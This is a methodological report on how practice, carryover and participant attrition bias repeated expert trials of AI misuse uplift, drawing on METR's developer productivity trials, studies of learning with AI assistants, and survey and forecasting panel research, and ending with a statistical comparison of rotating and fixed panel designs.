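Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2018) got a different result in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the Reproducibility of Cognitive Psychology*. They repeated nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language, and the effects were just as large among people who had done them before. They suggest that some tasks constrain people so much that earlier experience makes little difference. For example, knowing that an experiment is about reaction times does little to change how fast a person reacts.

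The two results are compatible if carryover depends on whether people can use what they learned in the other condition. A biologist writing a protocol has 16 hours to use anything she remembers, so the shrinking effects that Chandler and colleagues found are probably the better guide to the direction of the bias. They are a poor guide to its size, because recognising a question is much easier than remembering a laboratory procedure.

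### What people retain after using AI

Some recent experiments found that people did worse without a model after having used one, contrary to the assumption so far that a control participant benefits from having used a model last time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of problems, let a random group use an AI assistant, and then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems.

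| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI, after using AI | Solved without AI, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

These comparisons measure carryover almost exactly as a panel organiser would want, because everyone works without AI at the end and only their earlier condition differs. In all three experiments, the people who had used AI did worse than those who had not.

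The gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the real effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so more of them stayed in. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to avoid this, and the gap fell to 6 percentage points. Among people who had solved every pretest problem, the scores were 78 per cent after AI and 85 per cent without it, so differences in ability are less likely to explain the result.

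Using AI also seemed to make people give up more easily. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the final problems, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. In the second fractions experiment, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task.

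Other researchers have found similar losses in education. According to Liu and colleagues, Bastani and others found that practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered school pupils' scores when they later worked without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework.

But students can also learn more with AI than without it. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover trial with nearly 200 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another, on a different topic, in class. Tests taken afterwards showed that the typical student learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class. The researchers had instructed the tutor to reveal one step at a time and not to give the full solution.

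The obvious difference is that the Harvard tutor made students work through each step, whereas the assistant in the fractions experiments already had the solution and gave it to anyone who typed "answer?". People who took the answer missed the practice the control group got. The AI group did worse overall, even though one of the three final fractions problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one.

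The experiments also differ in how much participants could learn from the AI. Everyone in the first fractions experiment saw the correct solution after a mistake, with or without AI, so the assistant offered little that the control group lacked. The physics students, however, were learning new material. Both situations may occur in an expert trial. A biologist who asks the model to write a routine section of the protocol will learn little from it, but she may well remember the solution to a problem she couldn't have solved herself.

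The time between sessions probably matters too. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and don't know whether the losses would last even a few hours. Experts' reluctance to work without AI may fade long before the next round of a panel, but they may still remember a useful fact about virology. Losses therefore seem more likely if an expert uses the model in the morning and works as a control participant in the afternoon, and gains more likely if the sessions are months apart. This is a guess, since none of these experiments followed experts from one misuse trial to the next.

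Experts also stand to lose less skill from using a model than the participants in these studies. A virologist with a doctorate may gain less from practice if a model plans an experiment for her than a colleague who does all the work herself, but she won't forget how to plan one. If the lost practice would have taught her more than the model did, she will be a *weaker* control participant than the colleague, and the trial will overstate uplift. Organisers therefore can't assume that a trial with former AI users in its control arm gives a lower limit on the danger.

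## A repeated AI trial with returning software developers

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025 and repeated it later that year with newer tools and some of the same developers. The two published trials closely resemble a standing panel, although they measured productivity, not misuse. By the second round, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

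### The first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour.

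Every developer therefore worked in both conditions, as in a crossover trial, but switched between them many times. The tasks came from the developers' own to-do lists, whereas in misuse trials the organisers set the tasks.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

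The trial also produced some evidence about the effect of practice. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the result, and the slowdown did not clearly change over the first 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor METR supplied. Only one developer had initially reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI seemed to speed him up by about 25 per cent. A second developer later corrected his figure to more than 100 hours, and including him lowered the estimated speedup for this more experienced group to about zero.

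AI slowed developers down more on types of task they had often done before. The evidence for this, which Becker and colleagues call moderate, comes from developers' ratings of their own experience. If the same is true of virologists, repeating an exercise would reduce the uplift they get from a model.

### The second trial

The second trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, 10 of them returning and 47 new, who worked on more than 800 tasks for 50 dollars an hour.

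| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Compared with the first trial, the returning developers' result improved by 37 percentage points and the new developers' by 23. The data can't support attributing the 14-point difference to having taken part before.

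The interval for new developers lies within the one for returning developers. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives a ratio of time with AI to time without it that is about 15 per cent lower for returning developers than for new ones. The data are compatible with anything from 37 per cent lower to 16 per cent higher, so the true ratio for returning developers could be much lower, the same or higher.

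METR also recruited the new developers from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might help more on small, new projects than on the large, old ones they studied. If so, the choice of projects favoured the new developers, and the gap may understate any advantage the returning developers had.

Finally, the returning developers chose to come back. One developer from the first trial told METR they were "torn" between helping to update the result and using AI. Those who accepted may have been less attached to AI than those who declined, or more interested in the research. METR gives no separate first-round estimate for the ten who returned. If AI slowed them down less than the other six in the first trial, some of the apparent improvement is due to who came back. METR has published the data from both trials, so outsiders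 could check this if the records let them match developers across the two.

Taking part in the first trial may still have affected the developers. METR trained them to use Cursor and sent them tips during the trial. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, but 69 per cent kept using it afterwards, so the trial probably changed how some of them worked. They may also have heard that AI had slowed them down and become more selective about when to use it.

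### How the most enthusiastic users dropped out

METR reports that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit new participants for the second trial and keep earlier ones. One developer had said after the first trial that he was unlikely to return for this reason. METR does not report how many developers refused to take part, so readers cannot work out how much their absence changed the average.

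Developers who did join could hold tasks back. In surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose AI saves a developer 10 per cent of her time on six tasks and 60 per cent on another four, an average of 30 per cent. If she withholds those four tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent, however well it randomises the other six.

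Others submitted tasks, were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and never finished them. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. If developers abandon the slowest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones are quicker on average, and AI looks less useful. In the first trial, developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, not counting 24 that they dropped deliberately, most often because the task turned out to be too hard.

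The pay cut from 150 to 50 dollars an hour probably made all this worse. For the developer with the two-hour task, losing the coin toss meant 18 extra hours of work, for which METR would have paid 2,700 dollars at the old rate and 900 at the new one. A lower rate also favours people who have time to spare or care about the research. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed between the trials, so their effects can't be separated in the data.

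METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. This argument depends on developers' expectations helping to predict real gains. In the first trial, those expectations were badly wrong on average but still informative about differences between tasks. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers expected the largest savings, and more slowdown where they expected less. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias.

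The size of the speed-up is much less certain. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" on how much the effect has grown since early 2025. In its short *Progress Report* (2026), METR makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration", though it also calls the method unreliable. The intervals for both groups include no change.

Task times had also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran one task, and found it difficult to report how long that task had taken.

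### How much could the missing tasks matter?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimates that AI reduced task time by 6 per cent across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. For the developer whom AI helped most, it was 25 per cent.

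TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those included. This gave a speed-up of about 20 per cent. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large effect. It offers the figure as a rough illustration and gives no intervals.

Half may be too high an estimate of the missing tasks, because METR's 30 to 50 per cent is the share of *developers* who withheld some tasks, and each may have withheld only a few. But the missing tasks could be unlike any in the data. Cutting a 20-hour task to two hours, for example, saves 90 per cent of the time, far more than anything TFD found. The reanalysis therefore shows that selection could plausibly hide a much larger effect, but it can't put an upper limit on that effect.

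### What METR proposed and has published since

In February 2026 METR listed six ways to continue the research. Three are experiments:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit.
- Randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person always or never uses AI, would reduce the problem of withheld tasks. But it would make refusal more likely and the estimates less precise.

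The other three methods are to observe developers' ordinary work, ask them questions, and test AI agents on their own. None of these requires anyone to work without AI, and METR's later publications on productivity mostly use such methods.

METR had already tried one of them in a note published a week earlier. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and its estimates implied that staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real productivity gain, partly because people turn to AI for tasks where they expect it to help. The records include many tasks of the kind that developers kept out of the trial, so this method overstates the gain, whereas the trial understates it.

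In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts such estimates because those from developers in its first trial were so wrong. It hopes to question the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report, which would give it a standing panel.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, discussed Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He argued that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before and that standard economic models apply. Some of his colleagues disagree. *Notes*, METR's list of informal research updates, includes no new developer trial up to 16 November 2026, but METR publishes its main studies elsewhere.

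### What applies to misuse panels

Expert misuse trials already have the features of METR's three proposed experiments. The trials last a few days, everyone does the same exercise, and each expert works either with the model or without it. Withheld tasks are not a concern, because a virologist can't save the hardest protocol for a day when she has AI.

Fixed tasks make the rounds of a trial easier to compare, but they have a drawback of their own, which another note by METR (2026) helps to explain. Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and half writing four pieces of code, and AI then halves the time that code takes. Her old work now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. But she may respond by writing eight pieces of code a day along with the four documents. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, a gain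 of 50 per cent. An attacker could likewise switch to a method that a new model makes easy, and a trial that repeats an exercise from before the model existed will miss that.

Even if the tasks are fixed, experts can still decline to take part because they might be assigned to the control arm. A biologist who uses AI every day may not want to risk spending two days with only the internet. If the people who decline are the ones AI helps most, the trial will underestimate uplift. The problem may grow from round to round, since METR expects these selection effects to become stronger as AI improves. Measured uplift could then level off while the models were still becoming more dangerous.

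Refusals after random assignment also make the two arms differ, because the experts who stay in the control arm are likely to be those who work best without AI.

Biologists may refuse less often than METR's developers, who had to give up AI for half of the tasks they submitted from their own projects, over several weeks. A misuse exercise takes a few days and does not delay anyone's real work. But pay may matter more to biologists, who get little else from the exercise, whereas METR's developers were paid for work they wanted to do anyway.

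In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of what AI is worth to people, since the choice was hypothetical and an AI model had estimated the salaries. Still, an organiser who cuts fees between rounds, or keeps paying a rate that only just attracted people when AI was less useful, risks losing the heaviest AI users first.

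An organiser can at least check for this by asking every expert it invites, including those who decline, how much they expect AI to help. METR's developers made the same kind of estimate before they knew whether they could use AI. If the experts who decline expect much more help than those who accept, the panel probably understates uplift. A higher fee in the next round would then show whether money can bring them back.

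## Long-running survey and forecasting panels

METR's developers came back once, but survey organisations have put the same questions to the same people for decades, often with thousands of participants. A person's answers depend partly on how many times they have answered before. Panels of professional forecasters have a related problem, because the average forecast can change simply because different experts replied.

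Answering survey and forecasting questions is very different from doing a 16-hour virology exercise, so evidence from these panels is most useful for working out who stays in a panel and for distinguishing the effects of learning from the effects of people leaving.

### Unemployment and the number of interviews

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, contact each sampled home in four consecutive months and, after an eight-month break, in four more. Each month's sample therefore contains eight groups, from households giving their first interview to those giving their eighth. Each group is a random sample of the population, so researchers can calculate eight unemployment rates for the same month, which should differ only by chance.

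Reported unemployment differs systematically with the number of interviews people have already given, a pattern statisticians call *rotation-group bias*. Bailar described such differences in 1975 and Solon in 1986. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the unemployment rate is highest at the first interview, falls over the next three, rises at the fifth and then falls again. The rise at the fifth interview would be expected if the effect of the earlier interviews partly wore off during the break before it, although some homes also have new occupants by then.

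The gap between the groups has grown over time. It jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994, when non-response also increased. Krueger and colleagues think rising non-response is probably an important cause. An organiser of misuse trials therefore can't measure the difference between returning and new experts once and subtract the same amount in every later round. If experts become less willing to work without AI, an old correction will soon be wrong.

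The comparison also doesn't show which of the eight rates is closest to the truth. NORC, an American survey research organisation, notes that earlier interviews can make answers more accurate by giving people time to think about a topic. But they can also change the attitudes and behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

In a tobacco supplement to the same survey, smokers were more likely than non-smokers to drop out in every year, according to *Rotation Group Bias In Current Smoking Prevalence Estimates Using TUS-CPS*. Before 2003 this had no detectable effect on estimates of how many people smoke. In the three waves from 2003 onwards the estimates were too low, probably because smokers had to answer many more additional questions than before. An AI misuse trial could similarly lose participants from its AI arm if the organiser asks only that arm to keep a detailed log of every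 conversation.

Departures often bias results less than this. *Temporary and permanent non-response in HRS follow-up interviews*, by Michaud, Kapteyn and colleagues, says that people who leave surveys often differ socially and economically from those who stay, but that the resulting bias in estimates is often minor. This is because departures bias a result only if they are related to what the researchers are measuring. They were directly related for the smokers, and probably also for METR's developers, who stayed away because AI helped them so much.

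### Separating learning from departures

Survey researchers use *panel conditioning* to mean any change in people's answers or behaviour caused by their earlier participation in the panel. Conditioning and attrition both make long-standing members differ from new ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups measures the combined effect of both.

Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, developed a way to separate them, and tried it on an internet panel of Dutch households. One of their questions was whether people knew what campylobacter is (it is a bacterium that causes food poisoning). The method starts with four steps:

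1. Researchers put the question to a random sample. In November 2003, 19.3 per cent of 1,510 people answered yes.
2. They ask the same people again later. Two years on, 1,226 of them responded, and 28.1 per cent answered yes.
3. At the same time, they ask a second random sample that has not had the question before. Of these 891 people, 21.9 per cent answered yes.
4. They subtract the third figure from the second. The result, 6.2 percentage points, is the total bias from conditioning and attrition together.

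Without the second sample, the researchers would have concluded that knowledge of campylobacter had risen by almost 9 points in two years, when it had really risen by about 2.6.

The roughly 19 per cent of the first sample who dropped out could explain part of the 6.2-point difference. If none of them would have answered yes the second time, the yes rate for the whole original sample would have been 22.8 per cent, only 0.9 points above the new sample. If all of them would have answered yes, it would have been 41.6 per cent, or 19.7 points above. The effect of conditioning on the original sample is therefore between 0.9 and 19.7 points, before allowing for chance. When Das and colleagues allowed for chance, they could not rule out an effect of zero.

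Estimating a single figure requires an assumption about the people who left. If leaving had nothing to do with knowledge, conditioning accounts for all 6.2 points. If leaving depended only on the first answer, the effect is 6.0 points, and if departures shifted the result equally in both years, it is 5.9. The effect is statistically significant under all three assumptions.

The researchers also asked whether people had heard of a Dutch pensions foundation. Only 11 per cent of that sample had left a year later, fewer than before, so the researchers needed no such assumption. Even the lowest possible effect of conditioning, 3.4 points, was significantly above zero.

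The method assumes that both samples are random draws from the same unchanged population, which is hard to achieve with experts. If an organiser invites her best contacts to the first round and has to recruit beyond them for the second, the newcomers will differ from the original panel for reasons unrelated to practice or to members leaving.

Three of the four questions about knowledge showed conditioning, and Das and colleagues suggest that the first survey prompted some people to learn about the topic. The fourth question was about salmonella, which 97 per cent of people already knew. None of the ten questions about behaviour, circumstances, attitudes or expectations showed a significant effect, but the margins of error were wide enough to hide effects of several points.

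The effect on knowledge is worrying for misuse trials, because the Dutch respondents had answered only a single yes-or-no question a year or two earlier and had much less reason to look up the answer than a biologist in a trial would. But nobody tested whether they knew what they claimed to know, and some may only have recognised the word from the earlier survey, which would not be enough to satisfy the graders of a protocol.

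The newcomers in the Dutch study had never answered the campylobacter question, but they were probably used to surveys, because members of that panel fill in a questionnaire every week. Comparing them with repeat respondents therefore misses whatever both groups had already learned from other surveys. A comparison of new and returning experts in misuse trials would have the same problem if the new experts had already done trials for other companies.

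An organiser could use this method for any pass-or-fail result, such as whether a participant avoids a particular critical failure. Suppose that 20 experts work with a model in the spring and 15 of them return in the autumn, when 9 of the 15 (60 per cent) avoid the failure. Of 20 new experts working with the same model, 8 (40 per cent) avoid it. Depending on what the five missing experts would have done, the effect of earlier participation is between 5 and 30 percentage points. Chance adds far more uncertainty, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference between returning and new experts runs from about −13 to +53 points. The Dutch researchers could detect an effect of 6 points because more than 2,000 people answered in the second round.

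Another approach uses overlapping panels. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, analysed interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010 in a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They compared people who answered in the same year but had joined at different times, using a method meant to rule out attrition as an explanation, and found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some questions. Halpern-Manners and Warren (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, looked for conditioning in the unemployment survey by combining such comparisons with ones that followed the same people from month to month.

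The organiser of a standing panel could adapt this idea after three rounds. She would compare the second-round results of returning experts with those of only the newcomers who later accepted an invitation to the third. Both groups would then consist of people willing to return after their first trial, so a difference between them is more likely to come from practice. This works only if people's reasons for returning stayed the same. If the first model was useless and the second impressive, different kinds of people may have come back after each.

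### Learning from questions about inflation

The clearest effect of repeated questions on people's expectations appears in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks households every month, for up to a year, what inflation they expect. About 150 of the 1,300 participants are new each month. Kim and Binder (2023) found that repeat participants generally expect lower inflation and are less uncertain about it, particularly if they were very uncertain at first. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) reports a difference of about 2 percentage points between a person's first and third interviews, which is as large as many central banks' inflation targets.

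This seems to conflict with the Dutch study, which found no conditioning in questions about the future. But people can learn the current inflation rate between interviews by looking it up, whereas nobody could look up whether pensions would fall or when Turkey would join the European Union. The New York participants also answered every month. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022), citing earlier work by Warren and Halpern-Manners, note that conditioning is most likely when survey waves are close together. The gap between waves can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Dutch knowledge effects lasted one or two years.

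How researchers should handle the difference depends on whom they want to represent. *What's happening with inflation expectations* argues that participants are no longer representative after the first wave, so their later answers should not be used. That makes sense if the aim is to learn what the general public thinks. Kim and Binder suggest that repeat participants may be better informed about inflation or pay more attention to it. They also found that oil prices influence new participants' expectations more, so a researcher's conclusions about what drives expectations could depend on which group she studies. A company faces the same choice between first-time and practised users, and averaging their results would not give an accurate description of either group.

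### When the members of an expert panel change

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen professional economists to predict growth, inflation and other figures. In early 2008 it announced that the average forecast for growth in the current quarter had fallen from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent in three months. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition*, point out that the panel had changed between the two surveys. Of the 48 forecasters in the earlier survey, 42 took part in the later one, along with eight others, so some of the fall could have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

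They illustrate the problem with four forecasters, two of whom expect inflation of 4 per cent and two of 2 per cent, so the average is 3. If one of the low forecasters doesn't reply next time, the average rises to 3.3 even though nobody has changed her mind. If one of the high forecasters is missing instead, it falls to 2.7.

Such changes in who responds matter because some differences between forecasters last from one survey to the next. Engelberg and colleagues found that a forecaster's uncertainty about inflation in one survey had a correlation of 0.59 with her uncertainty a year later and 0.55 with her uncertainty four years later. For the inflation rate she expected, the correlation fell from 0.48 after one year to 0.11 after four. A forecaster's confidence therefore seems to be a more permanent trait than how much inflation she expects. If experts' standards for judging a model are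 equally stable, the departure of one strict red-teamer, such as the chemist who gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a 0, can raise the average score and look like progress.

Turnover among the forecasters was high even though nobody required them to leave. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 took part in each survey. About 25 of them answered again a year later, and ten others replaced the nine or so who did not. Many absences were temporary, since a forecaster who had skipped one survey had an even chance of answering the next.

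The Philadelphia bank does not know why particular forecasters fail to reply, though its staff suspect workload and holidays, so it is unclear whether people with unusual views leave more often. This also matters for *Delphi panels*, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. If those who disagree with the majority drop out, the remaining answers move closer together even though nobody has been persuaded. A company that runs several rounds of red-teaming should be equally careful about treating growing agreement as evidence. It could check for this by comparing the last ratings of experts who declined to return with the ratings of those who stayed.

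Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters instead of averages, or at least comparing the same people in each survey. For the early 2008 announcement, that would mean using only the 42 who answered both times. The bank's staff once considered a panel limited to forecasters who had taken part continuously since 1999, but by mid-2004 nobody had answered every survey.

In an uplift trial, comparing only the experts who took part in both rounds rules out a change of membership as the explanation for a higher score. But it also increases the effect of practice, because these experts have had the most practice and all of them are more experienced in the second round than in the first. Forecasters may be affected less, since forecasting is their job and one more questionnaire adds little to their experience.

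Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, wanted to get the best possible forecast from whichever forecasters replied. Economists often want to give more weight to forecasters with good records, but standard methods for choosing the weights fail when forecasters keep joining and leaving. One solution is to estimate the missing forecasts from the available ones. A simpler one, which Capistrán and Timmermann also propose, is to take the plain average and correct it according to how past averages compared with the actual outcomes. If the average has usually been half a point too high, for instance, the correction lowers it by about half a point.

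Engelberg and colleagues object that this correction makes no assumption about why people enter and leave the panel, and so gives no reason to expect the past relationship to last. Organisers of misuse trials have a more basic problem, because nobody ever publishes a model's true uplift. Inflation forecasts can be checked once the government publishes the actual rate, but a misuse panel could drift for five rounds with no comparable figure to reveal it.

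### Are newcomers worse, and do the weakest leave?

Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, tested directly whether experience makes the Philadelphia panel's forecasters more accurate. An average of 39 forecasters answered each survey, but only 1.4 of them were new, too few to support a conclusion from one survey. He therefore combined 96 surveys from 1991 to 2014, comparing the newcomers in each survey with its other participants so that all faced the same economic conditions. This method would also suit a small expert panel.

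First-time forecasters were no worse than others at predicting a single figure for growth or inflation. When Clements assumed that people need several surveys to learn, newcomers were worse at predicting inflation but not growth.

The forecasters also estimated how likely growth and inflation were to fall within each of several ranges. Clements thought experience might matter more here, because economists rarely do this in their ordinary work. Newcomers' estimates were less accurate for inflation, though the evidence weakened once he allowed for lasting differences in skill between individuals. He found no difference for growth. The results give limited support to the idea that practice helps most with unfamiliar tasks, an idea that the retest study of applicants for government posts also suggested.

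People who were about to leave made worse predictions of growth in the current quarter, with an average squared error about 50% higher than usual. There are two likely explanations. If weak performers leave, an expert panel becomes stronger from round to round. If people stop trying once they have decided to leave, the panel's ability doesn't change, but the leavers' last scores understate what they can do. An organiser could tell the two apart by checking whether an expert's scores were low from the start or fell only in her last round.

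Clements had 96 surveys to combine, but a company that tests four models a year with two new experts each time would have only eight newcomers after a year. It would probably also have changed the exercise at least once by then.

### Do frequent participants give better answers?

Survey researchers have long worried that online panels create *professional respondents*, people who answer so many questionnaires that they no longer resemble other people. The evidence is mixed. Das and colleagues cite two 2001 studies that found little sign of conditioning or attrition bias in an online panel representative of the US population.

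Repeated participation can improve the answers. In *Rotation Group Bias in Reporting of Household Purchases*, Bach and Eckman (2020) found that participants in a US survey of household spending became more likely over successive waves to report how much a purchase had cost, and less likely to round the figure. The researchers had expected them to become more careless. The number of purchases participants reported and the average amount they spent did not change.

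*Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a study of political trust, also found no harm from long membership. Members of a Dutch panel might have given stable answers merely because they were used to the questions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 823 people who had joined more recently. They reached the same conclusion in every age group except the youngest, which had only 28 people, too few to give a clear result. Most of the expert trials had fewer than 28 participants.

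Other participants learn to save effort. Das and colleagues describe a study by Mathiowetz and Lair in which people seemed to report fewer health limitations in later interviews because they had learned that each one led to more questions. If participants in a misuse trial have to explain every problem they find in the model's advice, returning experts may likewise report fewer problems to finish sooner, and the model would then seem to have improved.

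Kraemer and colleagues list such short cuts as one of three ways conditioning works. The other two are that questions make people think about a topic and that people give answers they believe to be socially acceptable. The paper also distinguishes learning how a survey works from learning about its subject. A virologist who returns to an uplift trial may do both, and she may also have formed a view of what the company hopes to find. If she thinks it wants evidence of danger, she may work harder when she has the model and rate its help more generously. She may do the opposite if she thinks the company wants reassurance, or if she hopes a company that wants reassurance will invite her back.

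Researchers without a fresh sample sometimes test whether carelessness varies with the number of waves a person has completed. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which describes an Austrian panel of voters, made this comparison among people who had completed up to 23 waves, using signs such as failing an attention check, answering "don't know" and giving the same reply to a whole list of questions. However, careless people may leave early, so those who remain after 23 waves could look conscientious even if each of them had become less careful over time.

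The people who run a study can change their behaviour as well. Das and colleagues report that Van der Zouwen and Van Tilburg reexamined apparent conditioning in repeated interviews about people's social networks and traced most of it to the interviewers. The staff of an expert trial might likewise explain the task less fully to a biologist they have met three times, or answer her questions more freely. Giving everyone the same written instructions would prevent the first problem, and assigning staff who don't know which participants are returning could prevent the second.

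## Rotation and refresh schemes

Organisers of misuse trials, like those of survey panels, can't stop participants from learning or losing interest, but they can decide how long participants stay. If they invite the same dozen biologists for every model, lasting differences in skill cancel out and they can detect smaller changes between models, but practice builds up. New biologists each time bring no practice from earlier rounds, but chance differences between the groups make the comparison less precise. Many long-running surveys compromise by replacing only some of their participants at a time.

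### Ways to fill the places

The simplest scheme is to recruit fresh experts every round. The organiser bars everyone who has taken part before, vets a new group for each model and randomly assigns the experts to the trial arms. Every result then applies to first-time participants. With a fixed panel, the organiser vets one group at the start and invites every member to each round.

In a *rotating panel*, a set share of members must leave after each round, even if they want to stay, and newcomers replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, which measures US unemployment, works this way. Each home is in the sample for four months, out for eight, and in again for four. Three-quarters of the homes in any month's sample were also in the previous month's, and half were in the sample a year earlier.

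The unemployment survey has the same mix of new and experienced homes every month, which makes change much easier to measure. Suppose that six of the twelve experts using a model in each round are new and six are there for the second time, and that experts have one fewer critical failure the second time. The average is half a failure too low in every round, but the change from one round to the next is correct. This works only if the practice effect stays constant, and the growing differences between groups in the unemployment survey suggest that it may not.

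A rotating panel also takes time to reach its normal mix of new and returning experts, because everyone is new in the first round. It reaches that mix in the second round if experts stay for two rounds, or in the fourth if they stay for four. Once the panel is running, the organiser can replace its members gradually without disturbing the mix. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began introducing a completely new sample of homes in April 2025, one rotation group a month, and planned to finish in July 2026.

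A *refreshment sample* is a group of new people whom researchers add to an existing panel, mainly for comparison. Nobody has to leave when they join. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, point out that each new group in a rotating panel can serve as a refreshment sample if the organiser picks it at random and gives it the same questions.

An organiser can also cap the number of rounds each expert serves. Statistics Canada, for instance, interviews households for its Labour Force Survey in six consecutive months and then drops them for good. Requiring a rest between rounds makes the work less of a burden, but judging by the retest experiments, a six-month rest would remove only about two-fifths of the gain from practice.

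### The case for overlap

Suppose n people use a model in each of two rounds, and the organiser wants to know how much the average score changed between rounds. Scores have standard deviation σ. The overlap λ is the share of people who take part in both rounds, and ρ is the correlation between their first-round and second-round scores.

Each round's average has a variance of σ²/n. The people who appear in both rounds make the two averages rise and fall together, which gives them a covariance of λρσ²/n. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

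variance of the change = (2σ²/n)(1 − λρ)

*Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Cantwell, 2008) gets the same result for government surveys with no overlap, half overlap and full overlap. The table shows the formula's results for 12 experts per round, assuming a standard deviation of 2 critical failures and a correlation of 0.6. It also shows how many experts the organiser would need for six rounds if nobody dropped out.

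| Scheme | Overlap | Standard error of the change (failures) | Experts needed for six rounds | Most rounds anyone serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh experts | None | 0.82 | 72 | 1 |
| Half replaced each round | 50% | 0.68 | 42 | 2 |
| A quarter replaced each round | 75% | 0.61 | 27 | 4 |
| Fixed panel | 100% | 0.52 | 12 | 6 |

A fixed panel therefore gives the most precise answer with the fewest people, but practice can bias that answer. Statisticians weigh precision against bias using the *mean squared error*, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. It is 0.67 for fresh experts, and 0.27 plus the square of the practice effect for a fixed panel in its second round. The two are equal when practice prevents about 0.63 failures. If it prevents more, the organiser would do better with fresh experts.

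In the working-memory experiments, participants improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on their second attempt, which would equal 0.56 failures here. That is just below the break-even point, but the trainee doctors who searched patient records for safety problems improved far more.

Replacing half of the panel is often better. Once the panel has settled and the practice effect is constant, the mean squared error is 0.47, whatever the size of that effect. This is lower than the error in the second round of a fixed panel if practice reduces failures by more than about 0.45. A fixed panel does better in later rounds if its members have stopped learning, because only the additional practice since the last round distorts the measured change.

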